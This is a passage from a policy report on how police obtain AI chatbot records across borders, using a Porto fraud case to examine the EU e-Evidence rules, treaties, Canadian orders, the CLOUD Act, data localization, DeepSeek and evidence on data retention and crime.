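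A judicial authority must issue or approve every order, and the rules are stricter for traffic data and content than for basic subscriber details. For orders covering traffic data or content, authorities in the provider's country may receive a copy and can object on certain grounds, such as press freedom or fundamental rights. The person whose data the police want can challenge the order in a court of the country that issued it.

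The Regulation applies to telephone and email companies, registrars of web addresses, and online services that either let users communicate with each other or store and process data for them. Services in the last group are covered only if storage is "a defining component of the service", in the wording published by the Irish government. A conversation with a chatbot is not communication between users, and Reed Smith's *Understanding the scope of the e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* confirms that exchanges with the provider alone are not enough. An AI company is therefore covered only if storage is central to its service.

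Orrick lists AI chatbots among the covered services but says lawyers must classify each service case by case. Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* treats online software as covered only if storage is essential to it. Storage does seem essential to ChatGPT and Claude, which keep a user's conversations until the user deletes them and can draw on them later. There is a good argument that a business interface that discards each prompt after answering is not covered. No court has decided this yet. The registrar that sold the Porto fraudster a false web address is much more clearly covered, because the Regulation names registrars.

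If the fraudster had lived in Lyon, a Portuguese order to the provider's Irish company would be the obvious choice. That would be a great improvement on mutual legal assistance, which Portuguese police used to need for data from Ireland because Ireland does not take part in the European Investigation Order, the EU's instrument for collecting evidence abroad. OpenAI's policy, which took effect eight months before the Regulation applied, told police from outside Ireland to use diplomatic channels in most cases.

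If the fraudster is in Montreal, the Regulation is much less certain to help. It applies to services offered in the EU, but this user received the service in Canada from the American company. The company could also object that US law forbids it from releasing the content. A Portuguese court would then weigh the conflict between the two laws and could uphold the order, change it or withdraw it.

Nobody has published response times under the new system yet. Many large technology companies have their European base in Ireland, and The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) expects the country to handle a large share of the orders. When Europol asked police officers about the Regulation in late 2025, before it applied, 8% were very familiar with it and 40% were not familiar with it at all. Denmark does not take part, and its police rely heavily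 on voluntary requests. One Danish officer feared that companies would handle these after the compulsory ones. Eurojust's *European Judicial Cybercrime Network holds 21st plenary meeting on digital evidence* (2026) reports that prosecutors and judges from across the EU met at the end of November 2026 to discuss how they were adapting to the new rules.

### Two conventions that are not yet in force

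The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty, had 82 member countries in June 2026. Its Second Additional Protocol would let police go directly to a foreign registrar to find out who bought a web address, or to a foreign provider for subscriber information. It would also speed up cooperation between governments in urgent cases. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists only four: Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia. Another 48 countries, including Portugal, Canada and the United States, had signed without ratifying.

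The protocol offers no direct way to get content, so it would help the Porto police find the Montreal user but not read the chats. Europol and Eurojust note that it also lacks the binding deadlines and strong enforcement of the EU Regulation. Countries can add conditions when they ratify. Hungary and Costa Rica require a prosecutor or another independent authority to issue or supervise each order, and their own prosecutors to receive a copy, according to the *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. A provider that stores its users' conversations probably fits the Convention's broad definition of a service provider, but this has not been tested because the protocol is not in force.

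The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime is further from taking effect. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Canada, Germany and India signed in 2026. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Vietnam was among the first three countries to ratify it, in April 2026.

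The UN convention works between governments and covers the sharing of electronic evidence for serious crimes. It would not let foreign police request records from an AI company directly; they would have to go through the authorities of a country that has jurisdiction over the company. Ratification may also change less than it appears to. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Vietnam declared that the convention's provisions have no automatic effect in its law and that it will apply them based on agreements with other states and reciprocity.

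### Canada's requests to foreign companies

Canada has tried to improve its access to foreign data without waiting for a treaty. Bill C-22, which the House of Commons passed in June 2026 and the Senate was due to take up on 21 September, would let police ask a court for authority to request data from foreign companies. Song and Graham (2026), in *Bill C-22*, say the bill aims to make it easier to move evidence across borders, since mutual legal assistance is often slow. The power covers subscriber information and transmission data, which show who was communicating, when and from where. It does not cover chats. The Deep Dive reports that officials named Google, Meta and OpenAI as examples of the foreign companies, and said that nothing in the bill would compel them to comply.

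A request could still be useful even if the company is free to ignore it. OpenAI's US company asks whether a foreign order would bind a company in the requesting country. An order approved by a Canadian court, on a form that binds Canadian companies, should meet that condition more easily than a letter from a detective. The police need only reasonable suspicion, which is a low standard, but American law does not demand much more for a name and an IP address.

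The bill would also help foreign police who need data from Canada. Portugal could ask the Canadian justice minister to enforce a Portuguese order for subscriber or transmission data, and the minister would apply to a Canadian court. In the Porto case, police could use this process to seek the name behind the Montreal IP address. According to Fasken's *Bill C-22*, this part of the bill, as introduced, would begin to apply 180 days after it became law. A separate part would let the government require some Canadian companies to retain metadata.

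Some courts have gone further than the bill and claimed the power to issue binding orders to foreign companies. In *The King v. OVH* (2025), an Ontario court upheld an order for data that the French cloud company OVH controlled on servers in France, Britain and Australia. It reasoned that OVH was "virtually" present in Canada and that its Canadian subsidiary had access to the data. OVH's appeal was still pending in June 2026. If that reasoning stands, Canadian police might seek a similar order against an American AI company that serves millions of Canadians. The company could then face a Canadian order to release chats and an American statute that forbids their release.

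### Freezing the record

Police can ask a provider to stop deleting data without first winning any of these arguments. Preservation is quick because it only keeps the data where they are, so lawmakers require less of police at this stage.

| Power | Who can use it | How long it lasts | In the Porto case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US preservation letter | US authorities, without a judge | 90 days, plus 90 on request | Freezes the chats in California |
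| Canadian preservation demand | A police officer, without a judge | 21 days, or 90 if the crime is under foreign law | Freezes the Montreal internet company's customer records |
| European Preservation Order | A judicial authority, or police with its approval | 60 days, plus 30 on request | Would freeze the chats if the provider's European company held them |

The US letter relies on a section of the Stored Communications Act that binds a provider only when an American authority makes the request. Portuguese police can send an urgent request to American authorities through the contact points that members of the Budapest Convention staff day and night. They can also ask the company directly. OpenAI's policy offers preservation to law enforcement and does not limit it to American agencies.

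A Canadian officer's preservation demand cannot be renewed, but a judge can issue a preservation order for 90 days. Prighter's *EU e-Evidence* explains that the European limit of 60 days runs while the provider waits for a follow-up request, so the prosecutor must send that request within the 60 days but does not need an answer by then.

A freeze needs a named account, which the Porto police do not yet have. OpenAI tells users before it gives their data to a government, unless the law forbids it, and it may also tell them about a preservation request. If it does, the frozen chats are safe, but the fraudster may destroy the laptop.

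### Will the record still exist?

A record survives if police discover the crime and freeze the record before the retention period ends. Suppose the offender deletes the chat on the day of the crime, which starts the retention period. Suppose also that a fast freeze takes five days from discovery, and that without one the provider does not preserve the record until a treaty request produces a warrant, 300 days after discovery.

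| Discovery | Fast freeze arrives | Warrant arrives | 30-day retention | Six-month retention (180 days) | One-year retention (365 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 15 | Day 310 | Survives only with a freeze | Survives only with a freeze | Survives either way |
| Day 45 | Day 50 | Day 345 | Lost either way | Survives only with a freeze | Survives either way |
| Day 200 | Day 205 | Day 500 | Lost either way | Lost either way | Survives only with a freeze |

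In four of the nine cases, the record is lost solely because of the treaty delay, and a fast freeze saves all four. Saving them through retention instead would require a provider to keep everyone's deleted chats for up to 500 days. One year of retention is enough for the two earlier discoveries only because the request took ten months. If it took 18 months, as in the Canadian officer's account, one-year retention without a freeze would not save any of the three records. Slow treaties are therefore a reason to preserve records quickly, which affects a handful of named accounts and works however long the treaty request takes.

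The strongest argument for retention is that police sometimes discover crimes late. If they learn of a crime 200 days after a relevant chat, only a retention period longer than 200 days will help. How much this matters depends on how many serious crimes police discover that late and how many of those cases depend on chat records.

The table also assumes that the freeze lasts until the warrant arrives. OpenAI's policy mentions one extension, for a total of 180 days. If the company allowed no more, a freeze on day 15 would end on day 195, and the provider would have deleted the record before a warrant arrived on day 310 under either of the shorter retention periods. If the request took 300 days, a 180-day freeze would not change the outcome in any of the four cases. Preservation helps with a slow treaty request only if the police can renew the freeze until the treaty process ends, or if the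 process becomes shorter than the freeze. The problem hardly arises under the EU Regulation, which requires providers to hand over the data within ten days.

The Porto police learned of the fraud on day 35, five days after the 30-day retention period ended. A six-month period would have given them 145 days to trace the purchase of the web address to an account and have it frozen.

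## Does storing data inside a country solve the access problem?

The Porto police may wait ten months or more because the company that holds the chats is subject to American courts. Some governments try to avoid depending on foreign courts by making companies store data inside the country. A Portuguese law of this kind would not have helped the Porto police, because it would cover people who use AI services in Portugal, and the fraudster used one in Canada.

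Two kinds of law go by the name of data localization, and companies also sell something that resembles it.

| Arrangement | Where the data are | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive storage | Only inside the country | The law | The Indian central bank's 2018 rule on payment data |
| Local copy | Inside the country, and possibly abroad as well | The law | Russia's personal data law, under which companies may send data abroad after recording them in Russia |
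| Regional storage | In a region the customer picks | The provider and its customer | The European storage that OpenAI has offered business customers since February 2025 |

Police need only a copy of the records, so a ban on storing data abroad gives them nothing extra. The main purpose of such a ban is to keep foreign governments from getting the data. Regional storage is arranged by contract, so it gives police no new powers, and people who pay with prepaid cards rarely buy it.

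### What localization gains and what it costs

Suppose the fraudster had lived in Lisbon and used the same Californian provider. If the provider had to keep a copy of Portuguese users' chats in Portugal, a Portuguese judge could order it to hand them over. If it refused, the police could seize the servers, but they could read the chats only if the encryption keys were in Portugal too. Portuguese authorities would not have to persuade an American judge, and the wait might shrink from ten months to days. Many crimes similarly involve a local victim, a local suspect and a foreign chatbot.

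Local storage can also limit what foreign governments obtain, but mostly when the company itself is local. An American court has little power over a Portuguese provider with no business in the United States.

Storing the text is cheap. If a million people each had ten chats a day, at 20 kilobytes a chat, a year's text would come to 73 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks. The main expenses are securing the servers, hiring staff and lawyers and, if the law also requires processing in the country, installing the chips that run the model. A large company can afford this in Germany or India, but a small one may decide not to offer its service in Portugal.

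Storing data in each country can also weaken security, because every extra store is another place to attack, and a company may guard thirty small stores less well than one large one. Separate stores also make abuse harder to detect. Anthropic ended zero retention on its newest models because some attacks show up only across many requests. If an attacker used accounts in six countries, and each country forbade the data to leave, no single team could see all the requests.

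Local storage gives police faster access by removing review by a foreign judge. A US judge who asks for probable cause delays a fraud case in Porto, but the same judge can also stop a government from obtaining its critics' chats. Local storage removes that check for every domestic agency, so its effect on privacy depends on how independent the country's own judges are.

Offenders can also avoid local storage. A provider works out where a user lives from clues such as the IP address and billing details, so someone who masks their connection may have their chats stored in another country.

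### Who controls the data

If a court can order a company to fetch records from abroad, it matters much less where the servers are. The United States reached that position after a legal dispute with Microsoft. In 2013 prosecutors got a warrant for an email account whose contents Microsoft stored in Dublin, and the company refused to hand them over. *Drawing Lines in the Cloud*, a law journal article, recounts that the federal appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft in 2016, departing from other courts' rulings. The Department of Justice, in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, then asked the Supreme Court whether a US provider must disclose emails under its control "even if the provider has decided to store that material abroad".

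Congress settled the matter before the Court could, by passing the CLOUD Act in 2018. The Act, which also authorised the agreements with Britain and Australia, added a section to the Stored Communications Act. Under that section of the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must disclose whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

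If a US company stores a German law firm's chats in Frankfurt, an American warrant can still require the company to hand them over. The 2018 rule applies only to companies covered by the Stored Communications Act, and the Californian ruling of 3 December left open whether that includes ChatGPT. But long before 2018, American courts were enforcing subpoenas for business documents held abroad, using the same test of whether the company controlled them.

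Canadian judges have also ordered companies to hand over data stored abroad, without a statute like the CLOUD Act. In a 2022 case, Montreal police wanted subscriber, transmission and location data on a Quebec resident who had allegedly used Snapchat in connection with child pornography offences. Snap held the data in California, and nobody could access it from Canada. The court still approved the order, according to McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*. The judge reasoned that the crime, the data and the company all had a real and substantial connection to Canada, where Snap offered its service and had an office in Toronto. A company that refuses such an order may commit an offence in Canada even if obeying would break another country's law.

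The order against OVH, the French cloud company, extended this reasoning. The RCMP obtained it in April 2024 to get subscriber information and metadata, but not content, for four IP addresses on servers outside Canada. The order named both OVH and its Canadian subsidiary, and Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld it against both in September 2025.

The judge found that the subsidiary had "possession or control" partly because it had once helped police with data on a German server. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critique by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, argues that cooperating with police does not show control over the data. The criticism has force because a parent company can usually instruct its subsidiary, but not the other way round. The judge's reasoning also makes refusal the safest course for other subsidiaries, because helping police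 creates evidence of control.

The order against the French parent rested on its "virtual presence" in Canada, an idea from a 2018 British Columbia case about the classified ads site Craigslist. Craigslist had told the police in advance that it would obey a Canadian order, so that case did not test what happens when a company objects.

Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, disagrees with these rulings. He writes that a Canadian production order has no force abroad, and that Google, being in California, has no legal obligation to comply with one. The disagreement is partly about law and partly about enforcement. A judge in Ottawa can address an order to any company in the world, but can punish only one with something to lose in Canada, such as OVH, which has two data centres there. A provider with no office, staff or bank account in Canada could ignore the order, unless it wanted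 to keep its Canadian customers.

A government that wants its orders obeyed can require companies to have a local presence, which may be cheaper than requiring them to store data locally. The directive that accompanies the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, for example, requires foreign providers to appoint a legal representative.

### When one state orders disclosure and another forbids it

OVH could not obey the Canadian judge without breaking French law. A 1968 statute bars companies from giving certain sensitive information to foreign authorities outside official channels. Those responsible risk six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. The French economy ministry warned twice that handing the data directly to Canadian police would be illegal. The justice ministry offered to speed up a treaty request, and OVH had already preserved the data.

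Judge Perkins-McVey held that the police could choose between the treaty and a domestic order. She accepted that the French law applied but gave it little weight, because France rarely enforces it and she saw no real risk of prosecution. That reasoning gives France a motive to prosecute the next company that complies.

OVH asked a higher court in Ontario to review the ruling. On 31 July, 27 months after the order, OVHcloud (2026) announced that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstruction of justice, and that they would contest the charges. OVH says French authorities would handle a treaty request within weeks. Even if they took the 18 months that the Canadian officer described to parliament, the police would have had their answer by late 2025. The direct order may still set a useful precedent for the police, but in this investigation it has been slower than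 the treaty process it was meant to avoid.

The EU has a more general rule that covers all personal data. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) on how a company in the EU should respond to such an order.

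1. The company checks whether an agreement lets the foreign authority ask companies directly. If one does, it can supply the legal basis for disclosure.
2. If there is only a treaty between governments, the company should generally refer the foreign police to its own country's authorities.
3. If there is no agreement, the company needs both a legal basis for the disclosure and a separate ground for sending the data out of the EU. The foreign order counts as neither.

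Few legal bases are available at the third step. The board considers consent usually unsuitable, rules out the contract with the user, and allows the company's own "legitimate interests" only in exceptional cases. A company may disclose data to protect the user's own life in some circumstances, but has less freedom to do so when someone else is in danger. The American emergency exception treats both cases the same way.

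If Canadian police asked OpenAI's Irish company for a Lyon user's chats, Article 48 would therefore normally send them to the Irish authorities. American police would instead serve a warrant on the parent company in the United States. The board says that Article 48 does not cover an order served on a foreign parent that then asks its EU subsidiary for the data. The subsidiary still needs a legal basis and a ground for the transfer, but it may be able to rely on a European Commission decision that the other country protects personal data adequately. Article 48 therefore protects European users least when they use American companies, as most of them do.

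A provider facing conflicting laws risks contempt of court in one country and a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover in the other. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a US judge to cancel or change an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States and the customer is neither American nor a US resident. France and Portugal have no such agreement, so a provider facing a conflict with their laws must rely on the judge's general willingness to respect foreign law, as OVH did in Ontario.

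### China, Russia and India

China's rules combine localization with a ban on direct disclosure. Operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle personal data on a large scale must store the data they collect in China there and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. The provider of a popular chatbot probably handles enough data to be covered. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so in practice these rules apply to Chinese providers. China's data security and personal information laws also forbid companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. This ban depends on where the data are stored, so it also covers a Portuguese user's chats on a server in Hangzhou.

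Since 2015, Russia has required companies to record Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside the country, and it blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for failing to do so. Lawmakers did not write these general rules with AI in mind, as the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Russia’s AI integration in criminal justice* (2026) notes.

A draft Russian AI law in March 2026 contained its own data localization requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law*. In June the government replaced it with a narrower bill and dropped a plan to ban foreign models, according to the Russian trade outlet CNews in *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026). The law that took effect on 1 September instead offers developers state support and possibly protected markets if they accept Russian ownership, data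 localization and conformity with "traditional" values, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026) in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*.

Russia's AI law requires "sovereign" models to run in Russian data centres. From March 2027 the government may require government systems and other sensitive sectors to use only sovereign models or "national" models, which may include foreign open-source parts. Existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026).

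India has moved towards requiring only some data to be stored in the country. Its 2023 data protection act lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts it. Rules published in November 2025 let the government name categories of data that the largest companies must keep in India. They also let it set conditions on giving exported data to foreign states. The main duties have an 18-month transition period. Both powers could apply to a large AI provider, but the effect depends on later government orders. Separately, India's computer security agency requires companies to keep system logs available within the country.

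### DeepSeek

DeepSeek collects, processes and stores its users' data in China, wherever they live. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, points out that this is not legally a "transfer" out of the EU, although several European authorities have called it one. A prompt typed in Porto goes straight to the Chinese company, and no European company exports it. The GDPR's rules on transfers therefore do not apply, but its rules on lawful processing, security and users' rights still do. European authorities have struggled to enforce those rules. Italy banned the service within 72 hours. Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app, and both declined. DeepSeek still offered Europeans no storage outside China a year after its R1 model appeared.

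For foreign users, the main legal risk is that Chinese authorities can demand their chats under national security laws. A user in Portugal is unlikely to learn of such a demand or be able to challenge it. Governments have mostly responded by protecting their own staff. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices and the Czech Republic banned it from its public administration, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). Storing the data in one country did not keep it secure either. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with over a million lines that included chat histories and secret keys.

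For foreign police, DeepSeek presents nearly the opposite problem from OpenAI. It keeps inputs for as long as the account exists, so if the Porto fraudster had used it and left the account open, the false email might well have survived a long treaty request. DeepSeek's policy allows it to share data with law enforcement agencies and does not limit this to Chinese ones. But the company would need official approval before it could lawfully answer a direct request from Portuguese police, so the request would have to go through Beijing. China is not a member of the Budapest Convention, so Portugal could not use the convention's round-the-clock contact points to freeze the record.

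Portugal could try a European Production Order because DeepSeek offers its service in the EU, but a court would have to accept that storage is central to a chatbot. DeepSeek has a representative in the EU for data protection requests, but receiving production orders is a separate role. A fine would also be hard to collect from a company with no known offices or servers in Europe.

South Korea had more success with DeepSeek, which suspended its service there, stopped sending data to another Chinese company and resumed service within ten weeks. Christakis attributes DeepSeek's cooperation to the Korean regulator's record, which includes ordering companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawful data. The regulator got these changes while DeepSeek's servers stayed in China. But it was acting to protect users' privacy, and no Chinese law prevented DeepSeek from complying. A police force asking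 for a user's chats would still need Beijing's approval.

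## Does compulsory retention help to solve or prevent crime?

Police can get a record from abroad only if somebody kept it, so many governments want laws that set a minimum retention period. No country has required general retention of AI chats for long, so nobody has measured the effect of such a law. The best evidence comes from European laws on telephone and internet records, which covered metadata but not content.

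Police can benefit from data that companies would keep without a retention law. Phone companies keep many records for billing, for example, and AI providers keep saved chats. A law adds only the records that companies would otherwise have erased, so its benefit is the number of crimes solved or deterred because of those records.

### What police could count

*Study on the retention of electronic communications non-content data* (Dupont, Cilli and colleagues, 2020), written for the European Commission, examined ten member states, seven of which had retention laws in operation. It drew on 34 usable replies from police, prosecutors and other authorities, 13 from communications companies, and 47 interviews. The authorities could not supply precise and reliable statistics on how many cases the data had decided. More than half said they had requested such data in at least 60% of their investigations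 over the previous two years. This shows that police use the data often, but not how often they needed a retention law to get them.

Figures on failed requests are no clearer. In Estonia, where companies had to keep data for a year, 37% of requests failed in 2018. In Germany, which had a retention law but did not enforce it, 21% failed in 2017 because some or all of the data were gone. The German figure for 2018 was 42%, but it leaves out five of the sixteen federal states. Police in countries without retention also told the researchers that they do not request data they expect to be gone, so the failure rate understates what they miss. But one German officer said that colleagues had adapted and could usually get a judge's approval and the data within a week.

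Older German research had similar problems. While parliament was debating the country's first retention law, the civil liberties group Humanistische Union cited a study of case files in which only about 2% of requests had failed because the data had been deleted. The law took effect in 2008, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in March 2010. The Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law then looked for gaps that the ruling had left, in a study that Albrecht summarises in *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung*. The researchers had no reliable figures on the ruling's effects and could say little about clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that police solve. The two years under the law were also a poor baseline, because an interim court order had blocked almost all access to the retained data for crimes committed by phone or online.

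### Leads that leave no trace in the statistics

Police reply that counting only the cases in which retained data were decisive misses most of the benefit. According to Dupont and colleagues, the data often matter at the start of an investigation, when they lead police to new evidence or to further victims and suspects. They can also confirm or contradict a witness. In the Porto case, the chat could lead police to the fraudster's laptop, and the prosecutor might then rely on the laptop alone at trial. The case would not be counted as one decided by chat records, although police would have had no suspect without the chat.

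This is a good objection to the statistics, but it does not show how large the hidden benefit is. Police could write down which record led them to which suspect, and case files often contain that information already. Many of the authorities and companies that Dupont and colleagues approached declined to take part, even when promised confidentiality.

In *Škoberne v Slovenia* (2024), quoted by Mildebrath and González Vidal, the European Court of Human Rights had "no doubt" that tracing telecommunications traffic could be of considerable importance to law enforcement, while acknowledging that no empirical data demonstrated this. The claim needs little proof, since one case solved through phone records is enough to show that they can be important. But it concerns tracing communications, not storing everybody's in advance. The number of extra crimes that general storage solves matters later,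 when a court weighs the benefit against the intrusion. The Court went on to rule against Slovenia's retention regime.

### What happened to crime rates

The first study of whether retention laws reduce crime was *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (2023), by the Hamburg economists Maennig and Wilhelm. They collected crime figures for 147 regions in 12 EU countries between 2000 and 2019. The countries introduced their laws at different times, from Italy in 2003 to Belgium in 2013, and several later cancelled them.

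The economists used difference-in-differences. They measured how crime changed in regions where a retention law had taken effect, then subtracted the change over the same years in regions that did not have one yet. If crime was following the same trend in both groups beforehand, the difference is an estimate of the law's effect. They adjusted for income, unemployment, age, education, population density and each region's long-term trend. They also ran the test in reverse, comparing regions whose country had cancelled its law with regions whose country had kept it.

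| Years after the change | All crime, law introduced | Property crime, law introduced | All crime, law cancelled | Property crime, law cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | −1.1%* | −0.9%* | +2.0% | +4.1% |
| 1 | −4.9% | −3.6%* | +4.1% | +8.3% |
| 2 | −8.3% | −8.2% | +4.3% | +8.9% |
| 3 | −9.7% | −7.3%* | +3.8%* | +9.6% |

An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Violent crime trends in the two groups of regions were already diverging before the laws began, so the economists did not interpret those estimates.

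A newer version of the study, covering 11 countries, found that property crime fell by seven to eight percent after two years, with no significant effect on violence, according to the University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026). Clearance rates rose only slightly. Maennig therefore attributes most of the fall to offenders' greater fear of being caught, and warns that this deterrent effect may fade as they find new methods.

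If the estimates are right, the benefit is large, because property offences make up about half of all crime. Crime also fell when the laws began and rose when they ended, which is reassuring. But the result depends heavily on the statistical method. With the standard version of difference-in-differences, crime went up slightly after a law began and down after it ended. The economists had good reason to reject that version, because it can compare regions that adopt a law later with regions that already have one, which can reverse the sign of the estimate. Still, because the finding changes direction with the method, it needs confirmation from other data.

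The 147 regions in the sample also amount to closer to 12 independent cases, because parliaments pass these laws for whole countries, and regions in one country share the same police reforms and recessions. Maennig and Wilhelm calculated their margins of error as if each region were a separate case, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The comparison group also shrinks over time, and by 2012 Belgium was the only country in the sample still without a law. Poland, Portugal and the Netherlands introduced theirs in 2009, so their third-year estimate is essentially a comparison with Belgium.

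The timing is odd too. Crime took at least a year to fall after a law began, but it rose in the same year a law ended. The economists attribute the delay to offenders learning slowly about new rules. Publicity around the court rulings might explain why crime rose sooner than it fell, but they do not test this.

The fraud figures would be the most relevant to the Porto case, and they are the least reliable. Recorded fraud rose by about a fifth or more in the year of cancellation, but fraud rates in the two groups had already differed significantly four years earlier. Too few countries reported cybercrime for the economists to analyse it.

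Patrick Breyer, an opponent of retention and former member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party, published a comparison of crime statistics that found no EU country where blanket retention had a significant effect on crime or clearance rates. This is weak evidence that retention has no effect, because national totals change for many reasons and can easily hide an effect of a few percent. In June 2025, EDRi and other groups told the Commission that there was still no scientifically proven link between retention and these outcomes. The Hamburg working paper had been out for more than a year by then, but it does not prove one.

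### How far back police look

Figures that EU countries gave the Commission for its 2011 evaluation are the most useful guide to how long a retention period should be. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that about 70% of the data were no more than three months old when police first asked for them, and about 90% were no more than six. In the 2020 study, only Estonia and Germany had statistics on the age of requested data, and in both countries most of it was less than six months old.

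If requests for chats followed the same pattern, six months of storage would provide most of the benefit of a year. But the figures cover only what police requested, which depends on what they think they can get. In the 2020 study, authorities in countries with mandatory retention most often requested data up to a year old, while those in countries without it most often requested data three to six months old. Requests for older data may also include some of the most serious cases. Most of the complaints about deleted data came from investigators of organised crime, corruption, fraud and money laundering, which can take years to investigate.

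### How much of this applies to chatbots

A retained AI chat may be more useful to police than a list of calls, because it can show what somebody planned. The telephone studies are therefore a poor guide to how often AI chats would solve cases.

They may exaggerate the deterrent effect, however. Offenders in 2009 could hardly do without a phone, although Breyer argues that retention pushed them towards unregistered SIM cards and services that hide their identity. An offender today can avoid retention by running an AI model at home. Existing storage has not deterred people who type criminal plans into ordinary accounts, and a law requiring providers to keep deleted chats probably would not either.

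The chatbot cases that have alarmed the public most involve violent crime, for which the Hamburg study found no effect. Longer storage would not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI already had the conversations and decided not to report them.

Government requests for AI records are also too few to have a detectable effect on national crime rates. OpenAI counted 71 in the second half of 2024, and even if it now receives a hundred times as many, European police record millions of offences each year. A test of whether keeping AI records helps therefore has to look at individual investigations.

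### A fair test for AI records

The test should start from a sample of crimes rather than a list of police requests, because police do not request records they expect to have been deleted. For each crime, evaluators would ask whether the police could have got the same information without a retention law. The invented figures below show how much the answer could differ from a count of how often police used chats.

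| Question | Investigations remaining |
|---|---|
| Would a chat have been relevant? | 1,000 |
| Had the user deleted it, or was it temporary? | 400 |
| Had the provider erased it before a preservation request could arrive? | 250 |
| Was the same information missing from seized devices, bank records and witnesses? | 100 |
| Would the chat have changed the outcome? | 40 |

In this example, retention makes a difference in 40 of 1,000 investigations. The fourth question matters because police often find conversations on a suspect's phone. When they have not identified a suspect, they have no phone to search, so evaluators should report those cases separately. To answer the last question, two reviewers could read each file with the chat removed and judge independently whether the police would still have reached the right person. They should also count suspects whom a chat cleared.

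A second test could use providers' existing deletion periods and would require no new storage. Where a provider erases deleted chats after 30 days, evaluators could compare frauds that police discovered on day 20 with frauds they discovered on day 40. If police identify many more offenders in the first group, deleted chats are valuable. Evaluators would have to compare cases close to the deadline, because bank footage is also erased and memories fade over time. They would also need evidence of AI use that does not come from the provider, such as the stray line in the Porto email.

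OpenAI may already have data for a third test in the deleted chats it had to keep for the *New York Times* case. It could say whether any police warrant covered those chats and, if so, what the police found that they could not have got otherwise.

Germany's plan to make internet companies store IP addresses for three months could also provide better evidence. Kurmann (2026) reports in *Sicherheit versus Freiheit* that experts doubt it will work. The law firm Gleiss Lutz expected the act to take effect before the end of 2026, but in mid-November the Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) was still urging parliament to reject it. Before the law takes effect, German police would need to start recording how often they fail to identify a suspect, or there will again be no baseline.

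A law that covered only some areas would allow a cleaner comparison between places with and without retention. Belgium's 2022 law is meant to do this, but Berthélémy and Lund (2026) object in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* that its criteria cover almost the entire country, which leaves very few areas without retention to compare. Area-based laws would also suit chatbots badly, since an offender can use a chatbot from anywhere.

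### What providers and police could publish now

Providers could publish four figures without naming anyone:

- the number of requests and the number of people they concern, since Slovenian police sent 393 requests for traffic data in 2019 about only 199 people;
- the age of the chats that police asked for, in bands such as under 30 days, 31 to 180 days and over 180 days;
- the number of requests that failed, and whether the user had deleted the chat, the storage period had ended or the provider had never stored it;
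- the number of preservation requests, and how many led to a production order.

Police could publish how long after a crime they learned of it, and whether they got the chat from a device, a provider's response to an order or a referral. They could also record what the chat contributed, choosing from a short list that includes a new suspect, a new victim, support for other evidence, a cleared suspect and nothing. This would make it possible to count the leads that police say the statistics miss.

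The age bands would be the most useful data for a legislature choosing a retention period, as long as police also reported the requests they decided not to make. If nearly all the deleted chats that police wanted were less than 30 days old, faster freezes would preserve most of them. If a third were between one and six months old, a six-month rule would have a measurable benefit to weigh against its drawbacks.

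## What harm can a store of conversations do?

A six-month retention rule would have kept the Porto fraudster's chats available to the police. It would also have kept the deleted chats of every other user, nearly all of whom had committed no crime. The harm depends on what those people typed and who else can read it.

### What chats reveal

A call record might show that somebody rang a clinic for nine minutes, and a search history might contain "chest pain left arm". A chat can also reveal the person's age, job and medicines, and that they have not told their spouse. People include these details to get better advice. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small study of students, participants tended to disclose sensitive information if they thought the chatbot needed it. Some gave up on anonymising their text if they thought doing so might make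 the answer even slightly worse.

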